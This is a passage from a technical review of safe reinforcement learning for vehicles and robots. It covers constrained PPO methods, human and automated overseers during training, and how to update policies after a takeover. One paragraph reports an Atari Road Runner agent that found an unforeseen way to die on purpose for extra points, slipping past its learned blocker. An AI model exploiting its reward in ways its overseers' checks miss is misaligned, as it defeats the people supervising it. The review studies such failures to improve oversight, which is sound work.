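The constraint increased clearance by about 10% but changed the collision rate by only 0.25 percentage points, or one collision in 400 tasks. The cost measured speed near obstacles, so training did not directly optimise for fewer collisions. Angulo and colleagues report neither the cost limit nor the number of training runs. The PPO-Lagrangian vehicle neither arrived nor collided in 2% of tasks, and they observed it stopping abruptly to avoid obstacles.

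A comparison in CARLA also found little difference between PPO and PPO-Lagrangian. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a collision rate of 0.262 ± 0.115 for PPO and 0.233 ± 0.089 for PPO-Lagrangian, and both completed very few routes.

CPO had a larger effect at a simulated junction without traffic lights. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained one policy to control the acceleration of three vehicles on fixed paths. The policy earned 10 points for each vehicle that crossed and 10 for completing the task, and lost 1 per time step. A collision added 50 to the cost, and the limit was 5.

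Over five runs, CPO's cost fell to around the limit, while PPO's ended near 30. CPO's return was also higher, at about −5 compared with −15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues' own version, which collects data from several simulations at once, reached the theoretical maximum return of 0. But the reward they describe has no collision penalty, so PPO's training apparently did little to discourage crashes. The experiment therefore does not show that CPO beats PPO when PPO's reward includes a well-chosen penalty.

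The limit was also lax. Without discounting, it would allow a collision in about one attempt in ten. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, a collision 20 steps ahead counts as 18 instead of 50, so the policy could crash more often and still meet the limit.

### Comparing methods across many tasks

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of PPO-Lagrangian with a fixed penalty on simulated robots. It tests eight methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Each method was trained ten times per task and level, for 500 million time steps per run, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table counts how often the final policy's average cost was below 25, and how often a method had the highest reward among those that met the limit.

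| Method | Met the limit (of 24) | Highest reward within the limit (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |

FOCOPS caps each change in the policy, as CPO does, but with simpler computation. P3O raises a penalty while the policy exceeds the limit.

The fixed penalty subtracted one point per unit of cost in every task. It was too strict in the easiest version of a task where a robot moves between goals. The cost of 10.2 was well within the limit, but the reward was 27.1, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. In the easiest version of a task where the robot pushes a block, the penalty was far too lenient and the cost reached 150.8. PPO-Lagrangian earned almost the same reward there with a cost of 17.6.

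Tuning the penalty for each task would have made the comparison fairer, but the results still show that a single weight does not work across tasks. In all 12 of the fixed penalty's failures, the cost was at least 35% above the limit, whereas PPO-Lagrangian failed only once, with a cost of 25.3.

PPO-Lagrangian's low rewards partly reflect its PPO settings. Tomilin and colleagues used a clip width of 0.3 in the main comparison. When they lowered it to 0.1 in a smaller test on the block-pushing task, the reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2 and the cost stayed just below 25. A designer who finds PPO-Lagrangian too cautious should therefore check the ordinary PPO settings before loosening the limit.

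*CRAX* does not include CPO, and results differ across the studies that do. *GUARD* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while methods based on CPO kept more reward but were less safe on complex robots. In *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit, and CPO was close to or above it during training. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that both failed on the harder levels of the FormulaOne task, but it trained them for only one million steps, and PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier may need much longer to settle.

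### Oscillation and impossible limits

The multiplier can overshoot because it adds up past violations. Suppose the cost falls from 3 to 2, then to 1.5, then to the limit of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, so it peaks just as the policy meets the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier slowly falls, and the cost can rise above the limit again.

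Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduce this oscillation by also adjusting the multiplier according to the current violation and how quickly the cost is changing. In *CRAX*, their method had fewer violations during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded the limit.

A safety limit is impossible to meet if it is lower than the rate of unavoidable collisions, such as the rear-end crashes in CaRL's tests. The multiplier then keeps rising until it reaches a cap or the car stops driving. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that a rising multiplier also enlarges the policy gradient, which makes training unstable. Dividing the combined advantage by 1 + μ would restrict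 its size but would not make the safety limit achievable.

### Choosing the cost and the limit

A limit on average cost allows some very bad episodes if the others are good. In a simulated car task in *Saute RL* (2022), CPO's average cost during training was 16.75, but one episode in ten had a cost of about 53 or more. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework for Safe and Robust Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaces the single multiplier with one that depends on the state, so it can be higher in dangerous situations.

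The designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, although a limit in collisions per trip is easier to discuss than a penalty weight. On 10 km trips, a limit of one collision every 2,000 km is 0.005 collisions per trip. Such a low limit is hard to enforce with PPO-Lagrangian. If each update uses ten finished trips, a policy that exactly meets the limit has no collisions in about 19 out of 20 batches, and the multiplier falls after each of them. A batch with one collision averages 0.1 collisions per trip, which is 20 times the limit.

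Designers can use a warning sign that occurs more often than collisions as the cost, such as high speed near obstacles, but they then have to show that limiting it also limits collisions. Stricter limits reduce reward. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO-Lagrangian's cost limit from 25 to 15, its reward fell by much more than it rose when they raised the limit from 25 to 35.

Some researchers tune the limit like any other setting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tried several combinations of limit and multiplier step size, and kept the one with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. This is reasonable when comparing algorithms, but a limit chosen this way no longer represents how much harm people would accept.

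### Accidents during training

A policy that meets its limit at the end of training may have exceeded it many times before then. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) notes that PPO-Lagrangian provides no guarantee about the policies it uses during training. Of the constrained methods whose training Tomilin and colleagues analysed in *CRAX*, all but FOCOPS exceeded a walking robot's speed limit during training, though all met it by the end. In two of the navigation tasks, all of these methods had noticeable violations, because the robot first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

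A high starting multiplier would not prevent this, because the network that predicts cost learns only from costs that have already occurred. CPO can respond sooner once it has measured a high cost, but it also has to estimate that cost from the policy's own driving. Neither PPO-Lagrangian nor CPO checks an action before the car carries it out. Researchers have also compared PPO-Lagrangian with human intervention in the driving simulator MetaDrive.

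## Organising human supervision during training

An overseer can stop a dangerous action before it does harm, which a limit on average cost cannot do. To use one, engineers have to decide what the overseer sees and may do, who chooses when to intervene, and when the policy gets control back. They also have to arrange enough supervision time, because PPO needs far more driving than a person can easily watch.

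### Blocking, stopping and taking over

In the strictest arrangement, which Saunders and colleagues used in their Atari experiments, the overseer approves every action before it happens. At each time step, the overseer saw the game state and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward.

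When the overseer blocks an action, a safe one has to replace it. In Pong the replacement was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's chosen move without the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again. Driving has no replacement that is always safe, since braking hard on a motorway can cause a crash from behind. The overseer can end the episode in a simulator, but on a road someone still has to bring the car to rest.

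In a takeover, the overseer drives until the danger has passed. This requires more skill than blocking, and it fills the training data with actions the policy did not choose.

Blocking suits what Saunders and colleagues call locally avoidable catastrophes, which a change of action just beforehand can prevent. They chose only catastrophes of this kind, so their overseers did not have to be good at the games. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake comes hundreds of frames earlier. Driving has both kinds. A car drifting towards a kerb needs only a small correction, but if a car enters an icy bend too fast, it may be too late to prevent a crash by the time the danger is obvious.

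An overseer in a moving car usually sees only what the car is already doing. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews research on driving systems that fail without warning, and cites evidence that drivers take over better when the windscreen shows the car's planned path. A PPO policy chooses one action at a time, so it has no planned path to show. The display would have to predict one by running the policy forward in a simulator.

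### Different actions or worse outcomes

An overseer can intervene because the car is doing something they would not do, or because they expect a bad outcome. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) expresses both criteria as formulas. Its overseer is a trained driving policy, called the teacher, rather than a person.

The action-based test makes the teacher take over when

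$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] < h$$

Here π<sub>T</sub> is the teacher, π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy in training and *h* is a threshold. The left side is low when the policy gives little probability to the actions the teacher would choose. If the teacher is certain to stay behind a slow vehicle and the policy gives that action a probability of 5%, the left side is −3.0, which is below a threshold of −2, so the teacher takes over.

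The value-based test makes the teacher take over when

$$V^T(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^T(s,a)\big] > h$$

*V*<sup>T</sup>(*s*) is the expected return if the teacher drives from state *s* onward. *Q*<sup>T</sup>(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the car takes the policy's action *a* once and the teacher drives after that. The difference is how much return the car is expected to lose by taking the policy's next action instead of letting the teacher drive.

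Xue, Peng and colleagues illustrate the two tests with a car behind a slow vehicle. The policy tries to overtake, but the cautious teacher prefers to follow. Under the action-based test, the teacher takes control every time, so the car never overtakes and the policy cannot learn whether overtaking works. Under the value-based test, the policy may overtake if the expected return is high enough. The table uses invented returns to show how the tests differ. It assumes a return of 10 for the teacher's own driving and a value threshold of 1.

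| Policy's next action | Expected return | Action-based test | Value-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, like the teacher | 10 | no takeover | no takeover |
| Overtakes on a clear road | 11 | takeover | no takeover |
| Overtakes into oncoming traffic | −5 | takeover | takeover |
| Follows, but drifts slightly towards the kerb | 8 | probably no takeover | takeover |

In MetaDrive, policies trained with the value-based test performed well within 200,000 steps, whether the teacher was strong, average or weak. A method with an action-based test did much worse under the weaker teachers. Its teacher also kept intervening throughout training, whereas interventions soon became rare with the value-based test.

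The value-based test depends on the reward, however. If the reward penalises collisions too lightly, a dangerous action will have only a slightly lower value than the teacher's choice, and the teacher will not step in. Xue, Peng and colleagues prove a limit on the harm done during training when the designer subtracts a weighted safety penalty from the reward. But the limit still depends on the collision penalty the designer chooses, and it rises with any extra return the car earns compared with the teacher. With a penalty of 10 points per collision, an extra 5 points of return raises the limit by half a collision per episode.

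The method also needs estimates of the teacher's values from several networks trained on the teacher's own driving. These estimates can be wrong in situations the teacher never meets, so the teacher also takes over when the networks disagree too much. A human overseer has to decide when to take over without any networks. Their instructions should at least limit intervention to danger and exclude differences in style, or the policy will learn to drive only as they do.

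### Human-triggered and machine-triggered intervention

A person who decides when to intervene has to watch all the time. A program can instead watch the car and call the person when the car needs help. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan compared the two arrangements using students who had little or no experience of MetaDrive, adding random control delays and changes of speed to imitate remote driving.

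In AGSA, the proposed method, a second learned controller requests each intervention. The person drives for a fixed number of steps, then judges whether the request was justified and whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one. These answers train the controller to time its requests. The table gives averages over three training runs of 20,000 steps. The safety cost rises when the car hits something or leaves the road.

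| What triggers the intervention | Steps needing a person's attention | Safety cost in training | Success rate when driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person (PVP) | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |
| The person (RLIF) | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| High uncertainty | 17,300 | 55 | 0% |
| A model of earlier interventions | 9,400 | 66 | 0% |
| A low estimate of success | 12,900 | 74 | 6% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |

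The two human-triggered methods trained agents that drove better than those from three of the four machine-triggered methods, so letting a program decide when a person should intervene does not help by itself. The uncertainty trigger can fail to activate in a dangerous place because the place stops being unfamiliar after a few visits. The model trained on earlier interventions reproduced its overseers' mistakes. In one example, it triggered a request for help while the car was driving safely, probably because people had been too cautious near hazards.

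The success rates also reflect differences in how the policies learn. Xue, An and Yan isolated the effect of the trigger in simulated robot tasks, using trained policies in place of people. On a walking task, AGSA scored 118, where an expert scores about 100. Replacing its trigger with the uncertainty trigger lowered the score to 18, and replacing it with the model of earlier interventions lowered the score to 6.

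Participants also found AGSA much easier. On a five-point scale, they rated the concentration it required at 1.6, compared with 4.5 and 4.7 for the human-triggered methods, and their anxiety at 2.0, compared with 3.5 and 4.3. Xue, An and Yan attribute the lower stress partly to people no longer being directly responsible for safety violations. On a real road, a program would take over that responsibility, and it still allowed a safety cost of 51 in about half an hour of driving.

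Someone who has not been watching also has to understand the situation before they can take over safely. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports that drivers need time to look at the scene and decide what to do, and that more advance warning generally works better. A request to take over may come too late if danger is already close.

### Returning control

A person who triggers a takeover normally also decides when to hand back control. The teacher in Xue, Peng and colleagues' method repeats its test at every step, so it can take control for a single step and then release it. AGSA keeps control for a fixed period, which was four steps by default in its robot tasks. Raising this to ten lowered the average score on a hopping task from 94 to 31. Xue, An and Yan suggest that longer interventions move the training data further from what the policy would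 experience alone.

Those overseers were trained policies, which react instantly. At ten steps a second, four steps last 0.4 seconds, which is too little time for a person to do much. A human overseer needs to keep control until the car is out of danger, even if the longer intervention makes the data less useful.

### Training a blocker on the overseer's decisions

Saunders and colleagues tried to limit human supervision to the start of training. Two of the researchers oversaw the agents for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The program recorded every state, the action the agent proposed, and whether the overseer blocked it. The researchers paused the game and trained a *blocker*, a neural network that imitates the blocking decisions. The blocker then replaced the human overseers, and training continued at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

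The Pong and Road Runner agents used A3C and the Space Invaders agent used a version of DQN, so none of them used PPO. The blocker does not depend on the learning algorithm, so it could also supervise a PPO agent, although the PPO update would still have to account for the actions the blocker replaced.

The blocker scores how likely an action is to be catastrophic, and the program blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold lets through fewer catastrophic actions but blocks more harmless ones. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the task.

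In Pong and Space Invaders, the method prevented every catastrophe, and the agents learned to play well. They improved faster than agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them. The Pong blocker worked equally well on other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The blocker had to stay on permanently, though. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, it still attempted a catastrophic action about once every 100,000 frames, because it kept forgetting what it had learned. At that rate, a PPO run of 300 million steps would include 3,000 attempts, and a blocker that caught 99% of them would let 30 through.

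A more serious weakness appeared in Road Runner, where the player runs from a coyote. Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of that level and score more points than it could on the second. An early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker failed to prevent this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

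The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which shows that a few inconsistent decisions by an overseer can make a blocker much less effective. The new rate was fifty times lower than the 0.005 without oversight, but it still meant one death every 10,000 frames.

Blocking can also prevent the agent from producing the examples needed to train a blocker. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers. After an overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would have taken 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

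### The hours of watching that PPO needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

*C* is the total time, *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the blocker. In Pong, *t*<sub>human</sub> was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and *N*<sub>cat</sub> was 120. Multiplying them gives a total of 4.4 hours.

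The estimate rises steeply as catastrophes become rarer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, ρ was about 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of uninterrupted work. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges they can fall from, and Saunders and colleagues expect the work to take at least a year. They conclude that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

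A blocker can still save a lot of work on simple tasks. In a 2018 summary, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have needed 125 hours to oversee all 5 million frames of Space Invaders training, compared with the four hours they spent labelling.

The table shows how long a person would need to supervise PPO training. The times are based on ten steps a second for watching a car drive, and on 0.8 seconds for approving each action, as measured in Pong.

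| Training steps | Watching at normal speed | Approving every action | Watching in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000, as in the AGSA experiment | 0.6 hours | 4.4 hours | less than a day |
| 10 million | 278 hours | 2,222 hours | 7 weeks |
| 300 million, as in CaRL | 8,333 hours | 66,667 hours | 4 years |

Running many simulators at once shortens training but does not reduce the total hours of human supervision. Supervising CaRL's 128 simulators would take 128 people about 65 hours each. The AGSA experiment needed so few steps partly because it used off-policy learners.

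A blocker would reduce these hours, but copying the Atari schedule would be risky. Its four and a half hours, at ten steps a second, cover 162,000 steps, or 79 PPO batches of 2,048. A run of ten million steps has nearly 4,900 batches, so the blocker would learn only from the policy's earliest behaviour and then supervise it in situations that no overseer had seen. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods as the agent's behaviour changes. They also suggest having the agent look for catastrophes early, so that the blocker gets examples sooner, and calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar situation. For this last approach, the rule for calling the person must never miss a new kind of danger.

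### Delay, fatigue and lapses

An overseer who watches constantly may still intervene too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and the overseer takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car covers 30 metres and the policy takes 15 more actions before the overseer intervenes. If the overseer then brakes at 4.5 m/s², the limit in Ye and colleagues' simulation, the car needs another 44 metres to stop. Saunders and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable for tasks that are inherently fast.

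According to the studies reviewed in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, drivers often react more slowly after a period of automated driving, especially when they are distracted or tired. The worst case is a failure without a warning, because the driver may not realise that they need to act. In one study described in *From Awareness to Intent*, lane keeping failed silently, and drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. In another study, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

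A policy in training also makes mistakes without warning. But its overseer expects them, so studies of ordinary drivers may exaggerate the problem early in training, when mistakes are frequent. These studies become more relevant as the policy improves.

Attention declines when people watch for rare events. *Underload on the Road* reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. The decline is more likely when the task demands little. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* adds that people in this state are prone to distraction and drowsiness, and may start doing something else.

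Some driving studies find only a small effect. In a simulator experiment in *Mind the road*, hazard detection times rose slightly under partial automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving. Neither the time spent driving nor the type of driving had a significant effect by itself.

As training succeeds, catastrophes become rarer and the overseer's attention is more likely to lapse. At ten steps a second, the change in Pong from one catastrophic observation in 166 to one in 100,000 would lengthen the average gap between them from 17 seconds to 2.8 hours. An overseer could then finish a shift without having to act. Occasional staged hazards would help by checking that the overseer is still alert, and so would short shifts. Xue, An and Yan limited their sessions to 30 minutes, with at least three hours of rest afterwards.

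### Safety rules in place of a person

A program with fixed rules reacts immediately and never gets tired. The safety module in Ye and colleagues' lane-change experiment is such a program. When the module replaces one of the policy's actions, it also penalises the policy.

A programmed rule might block a lane change if the car behind in the target lane would arrive within three seconds. If that car is 15 metres back and closing at 6 m/s, it would arrive in 2.5 seconds, so the program keeps the controlled car in its lane. The check takes almost no time and works equally well in 128 simulators.

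Ye and colleagues do not explain how their module identifies catastrophic actions. They also report no test with the module switched off, so their 0.5% collision rate is for the policy and the module combined.

Rules cover only the dangers that someone has foreseen and the car can measure. Saunders and colleagues doubt that handwritten rules can cope with complex settings, where accidents take many forms. Stricter rules can also hinder driving, as when Ye and colleagues' most cautious gap rule left many lane changes unfinished. A person still has to write the rules, choose the thresholds, and watch for dangers that the rules miss.

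### Learned intervention agents

Two systems from 2026 learn when to intervene and what to do. Both supervise a robot arm that learns off-policy, and neither uses PPO.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses lack of progress to decide when to intervene. A network estimates how close the robot is to finishing, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The system adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, then multiplies the total by the share of the task that remains to get a score. Suppose the expected rate is 0.02 per step and the system looks back over five steps. If we ignore the smaller weight it gives to older steps, a robot stuck at 0.3 for all five has a score of 5 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.07. A single step without progress gives only 0.014, so a brief pause does not trigger an intervention.

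When the score is too high, the system searches its records for a similar failure that was followed by success. A second policy then steers the robot towards the state that led to that success. Across five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, an existing method. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

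The trigger is designed for a robot that is stuck, which Deng and colleagues consider the main source of human work in this kind of training. It may miss dangers that arise while the system is making good progress, such as a car about to hit someone. They acknowledge that people are still needed for failures that are rare, unsafe or unlike anything in the records, which are the failures that matter most in safety-critical work.

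*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the intervention agent alongside the policy. This agent chooses among three controllers: the policy itself, one that guides the arm back to a demonstrated path, and one that follows a programmed plan for the task. Each call for help carries a small penalty. The system periodically makes the policy work without automated help and measures its progress along a demonstrated path. These unassisted periods grow longer after repeated successes and shorter after large deviations or safety problems.

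In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate rose from 0% to 88%. Across five tasks, people controlled the robot for 0.77% of steps, compared with 18.84% for UniIntervene and 54.03% for HIL-SERL. The UniIntervene and HIL-SERL figures are higher than in the earlier study, but two of the five tasks were different.

Automated helpers and people together controlled the robot for 56% of steps during this training. Much of the human work had moved into preparing the helpers. When Lin and colleagues removed the programmed plan, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tested.

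A person can still override the robot, which happened mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The 0.77% of steps under human control does not include the time spent watching. In a two-hour run, that share would be less than a minute of control, but someone would have to watch for the full two hours to be ready to intervene.

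## Updating PPO after a human takes control

When an overseer intervenes, the training program has two actions for the same time step, the one the policy proposed and the one the car carried out. The reward and next state result from the action the car carried out, but PPO's probability ratio must be calculated for an action the policy chose. The designer therefore has to decide what to record and which steps PPO should learn from.

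### Two recording errors

One mistake is to record the action the policy proposed with the reward and next state that followed from the overseer's action. Suppose a car is closing on a stationary lorry and the policy proposes to accelerate, but the overseer takes over and brakes. The state before the takeover has a value of −20, the reward is −1, and the next state has a value of −5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the one-step error is −1 − 4.95 + 20, or about +14, so PPO makes accelerating towards the lorry more likely. Without the overseer, a crash with a reward of −100 would have given an error of −80.

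The error shrinks once the value network has learned that the overseer rescues the car in this situation. But the dangerous proposal can still keep an advantage, because accelerating makes the overseer take over, and the overseer drives better than the policy would if it braked clumsily and stayed in control.

The other mistake is to record the human's action as if the policy had chosen it. Suppose the policy's steering follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the human steers 0.5. The policy would steer that far in that direction about once in 3.5 million steps. If an update moves the mean to *m* and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the probability ratio for the human's action becomes

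$$\rho = \exp\left(\frac{0.5^2 - (0.5 - m)^2}{2 \times 0.1^2}\right)$$

With a positive advantage and a clip width of 0.2, the action stops contributing to the update when this ratio reaches 1.2. That happens at *m* = 0.0037, less than 1% of the way to the human's action. An ordinary exploratory action of 0.1 would let the mean move by 0.020 before clipping. PPO therefore learns least from the corrections that differ most from the policy's own behaviour. If every batch contained the same correction and each update stopped at the clip, the mean would need 66 batches to come within 0.1 of the human's steering.

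When the advantage is negative, clipping does not limit the term as the ratio rises, so a single takeover step can dominate the gradient. If other updates move the mean by 0.05 towards the human's action, the ratio for that action reaches 10.8, compared with only 1.5 for the ordinary action of 0.1.

Recording the human's action also biases the gradient. When the policy samples its own steering actions, they fall equally often on either side of the mean. If the value network's error is the same for all of them, the resulting pushes to the left and right cancel on average. The human's corrections in a given situation mostly fall on one side, so the same error pushes the policy consistently towards or away from them.

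Experiments with automated safeguards show that such mismatches can affect training. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) tested PPO in a resource-gathering game where some actions are invalid. In one version, the program chose only valid actions but calculated the gradient as if the policy had chosen freely. The policy then changed far more between updates than in any other version. This version still earned the highest reward on almost every map, but on a 24 × 24 map it took 49% of the training time to converge, versus about 12% for the version without the mismatch.

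In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared ways of recording a replaced action on a simulated four-rotor drone. A program checked each action the agent proposed and replaced unsafe ones with random safe actions. The researchers averaged results over five algorithms, including two versions of PPO, with ten training runs each. Recording the replacement action reduced performance, notably with PPO. Recording the proposed action and subtracting a fixed penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The researchers recommend using the penalty where possible and recording the replacement action only with off-policy methods.

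However, their safety program stays on after training, so an unsafe proposal never reaches the motors. A policy that will later drive without its overseer has to propose safe actions itself.

### Why the policy gradient vanishes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, derived what a policy-gradient method should do with human-driven steps. They treat the overseer and the policy as one *mixed policy*. Let *I*(*s*) be the probability that the overseer has control in state *s*, and let π<sub>H</sub> be the overseer's own policy. The probability that the vehicle carries out action *a* is then

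$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = I(s)\,\pi_H(a \mid s) + (1 - I(s))\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The mixed policy chose every action in the data, so the policy gradient applies to it without a mismatch. The gradient needs the derivative of log π<sub>mix</sub> with respect to the parameters θ. Neither *I*(*s*) nor π<sub>H</sub> depends on θ, so only the last term contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{mix}} = \frac{(1 - I(s))\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s)} = K(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

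$$K(s,a) = \frac{(1 - I(s))\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the overseer always takes control in a state, *K* is 0 and the gradient vanishes there. This makes sense because changing the policy's steering has no effect on the car while someone else is holding the wheel. In states where the overseer never takes control, *K* is 1 and the ordinary policy gradient remains. Wang and colleagues describe *K* as a mask.

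The program cannot calculate *K* exactly because *I*(*s*) and π<sub>H</sub> are unknown. Wang and colleagues replace it with 1 for steps the policy controlled and 0 for steps the overseer controlled. They regard this as an approximation that could be poor when *I*(*s*) is far from both 0 and 1. But under their assumptions the replacement adds noise but no bias, because *K* is the probability that the policy was in control, given the state and the action. For example, if the overseer takes control half the time and chooses a certain action with probability 0.6, while the policy chooses it with probability 0.2, then *K* is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The policy was in control for a quarter of the steps with that action, so the zeros and ones also average 0.25.

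Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) reach the same result in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*. One line of their derivation moves the factor 1 − *I*(*s*) outside an average over states, which is not valid in general, but the next line has the same *K* as in Wang and colleagues' derivation. They cite the earlier paper, so their result is more a check on the algebra than an independent discovery. They conclude that policy-gradient methods are less suitable for learning directly from an overseer's actions, and build their method on SAC.

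Both derivations assume that the decision to intervene depends only on the state. This is roughly true of a person who watches a moving car and reacts to its position and speed. It is false when the overseer approves or rejects each proposed action, as in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments. Changing the policy then changes how often the overseer intervenes, so the gradient on blocked steps is not zero. The correct gradient uses the proposed action on those steps and everything that followed from it. Masking the blocked steps would discard the information about which actions the overseer rejects.

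If the human's decision to take over depends only on the state, recording the policy's proposed actions during a takeover does not favour dangerous actions on average, because the outcome is the same whatever the policy proposes. Recording them only adds noise, which masking removes.

### Learning from the human by imitation

Masking means that PPO learns nothing directly from the steps where the policy most needs to improve. In Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning (IARL), Wang and colleagues therefore add an *imitation loss*, which trains the policy to act more like the overseer on those steps. They also subtract an intervention penalty from the reward for every step under the overseer's control, so that PPO learns to avoid situations that lead to a takeover.

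With PPO's clipping, the objective to maximise would be

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{policy}} \min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t\right) - \alpha \sum_{\text{human}} \left(m_\theta(s_t) - a_t^H\right)^2\right]$$

The first sum covers the steps the policy controlled and the second covers the steps the human controlled. The policy's mean action is *m*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), the human's action is *a*<sup>H</sup>, and α weights the imitation loss. In the steering example, this loss keeps pulling the mean towards 0.5 throughout the gradient steps on a batch, whereas the clipped objective would stop at 0.0037.

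Wang and colleagues used the version of PPO that penalises the distance between the old and new policies instead of clipping, so they did not test this exact formula. The correct PPO objective for implementing their method is in their supplement, because the imitation term has the wrong sign in the main text.

The IARL experiments used a simulated drone that had to cross a 10-metre square scattered with walls and buckets. The drone trained on 90 layouts for up to a million time steps and was tested on ten others. The overseer was a program with two parts. One part, trained on 50,000 time steps in which people had kept a drone safe, decided when to intervene. The other planned a path using the true positions of the obstacles and steered the drone along it.

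The drone earned at most 7 points per step, for flying towards the goal at 0.2 m/s, and lost 5 points for each step under the overseer's control. The overseer prevented about 95% of collisions. Wang and colleagues discarded the episodes that still ended in a collision, so IARL never learned from a crash. Ordinary PPO trained without an overseer and lost 25 points for each collision.

| Training method | Collisions when flying alone |
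|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded expert flights | 40% |
| DAgger (the expert labels states that the policy reaches) | 24% |
| PPO without an overseer | 22.5% |
| IARL without the imitation loss | 42% |
| IARL with the imitation loss | 0% |

Without the imitation loss, IARL performed acceptably with the overseer present but crashed almost twice as often as ordinary PPO when flying alone. It had learned to avoid takeovers but not how to handle the situations that caused them. Masking plus a penalty can therefore produce a worse controller than training without an overseer does, even though the training is much safer.

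The 0% figure averages the last five evaluations on the same ten layouts, so it does not show that collisions are rare enough for safety-critical work. Wang and colleagues did not test the imitation loss without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unclear. The policy also imitated a planner that knew where every obstacle was, and a human pilot would be less consistent.

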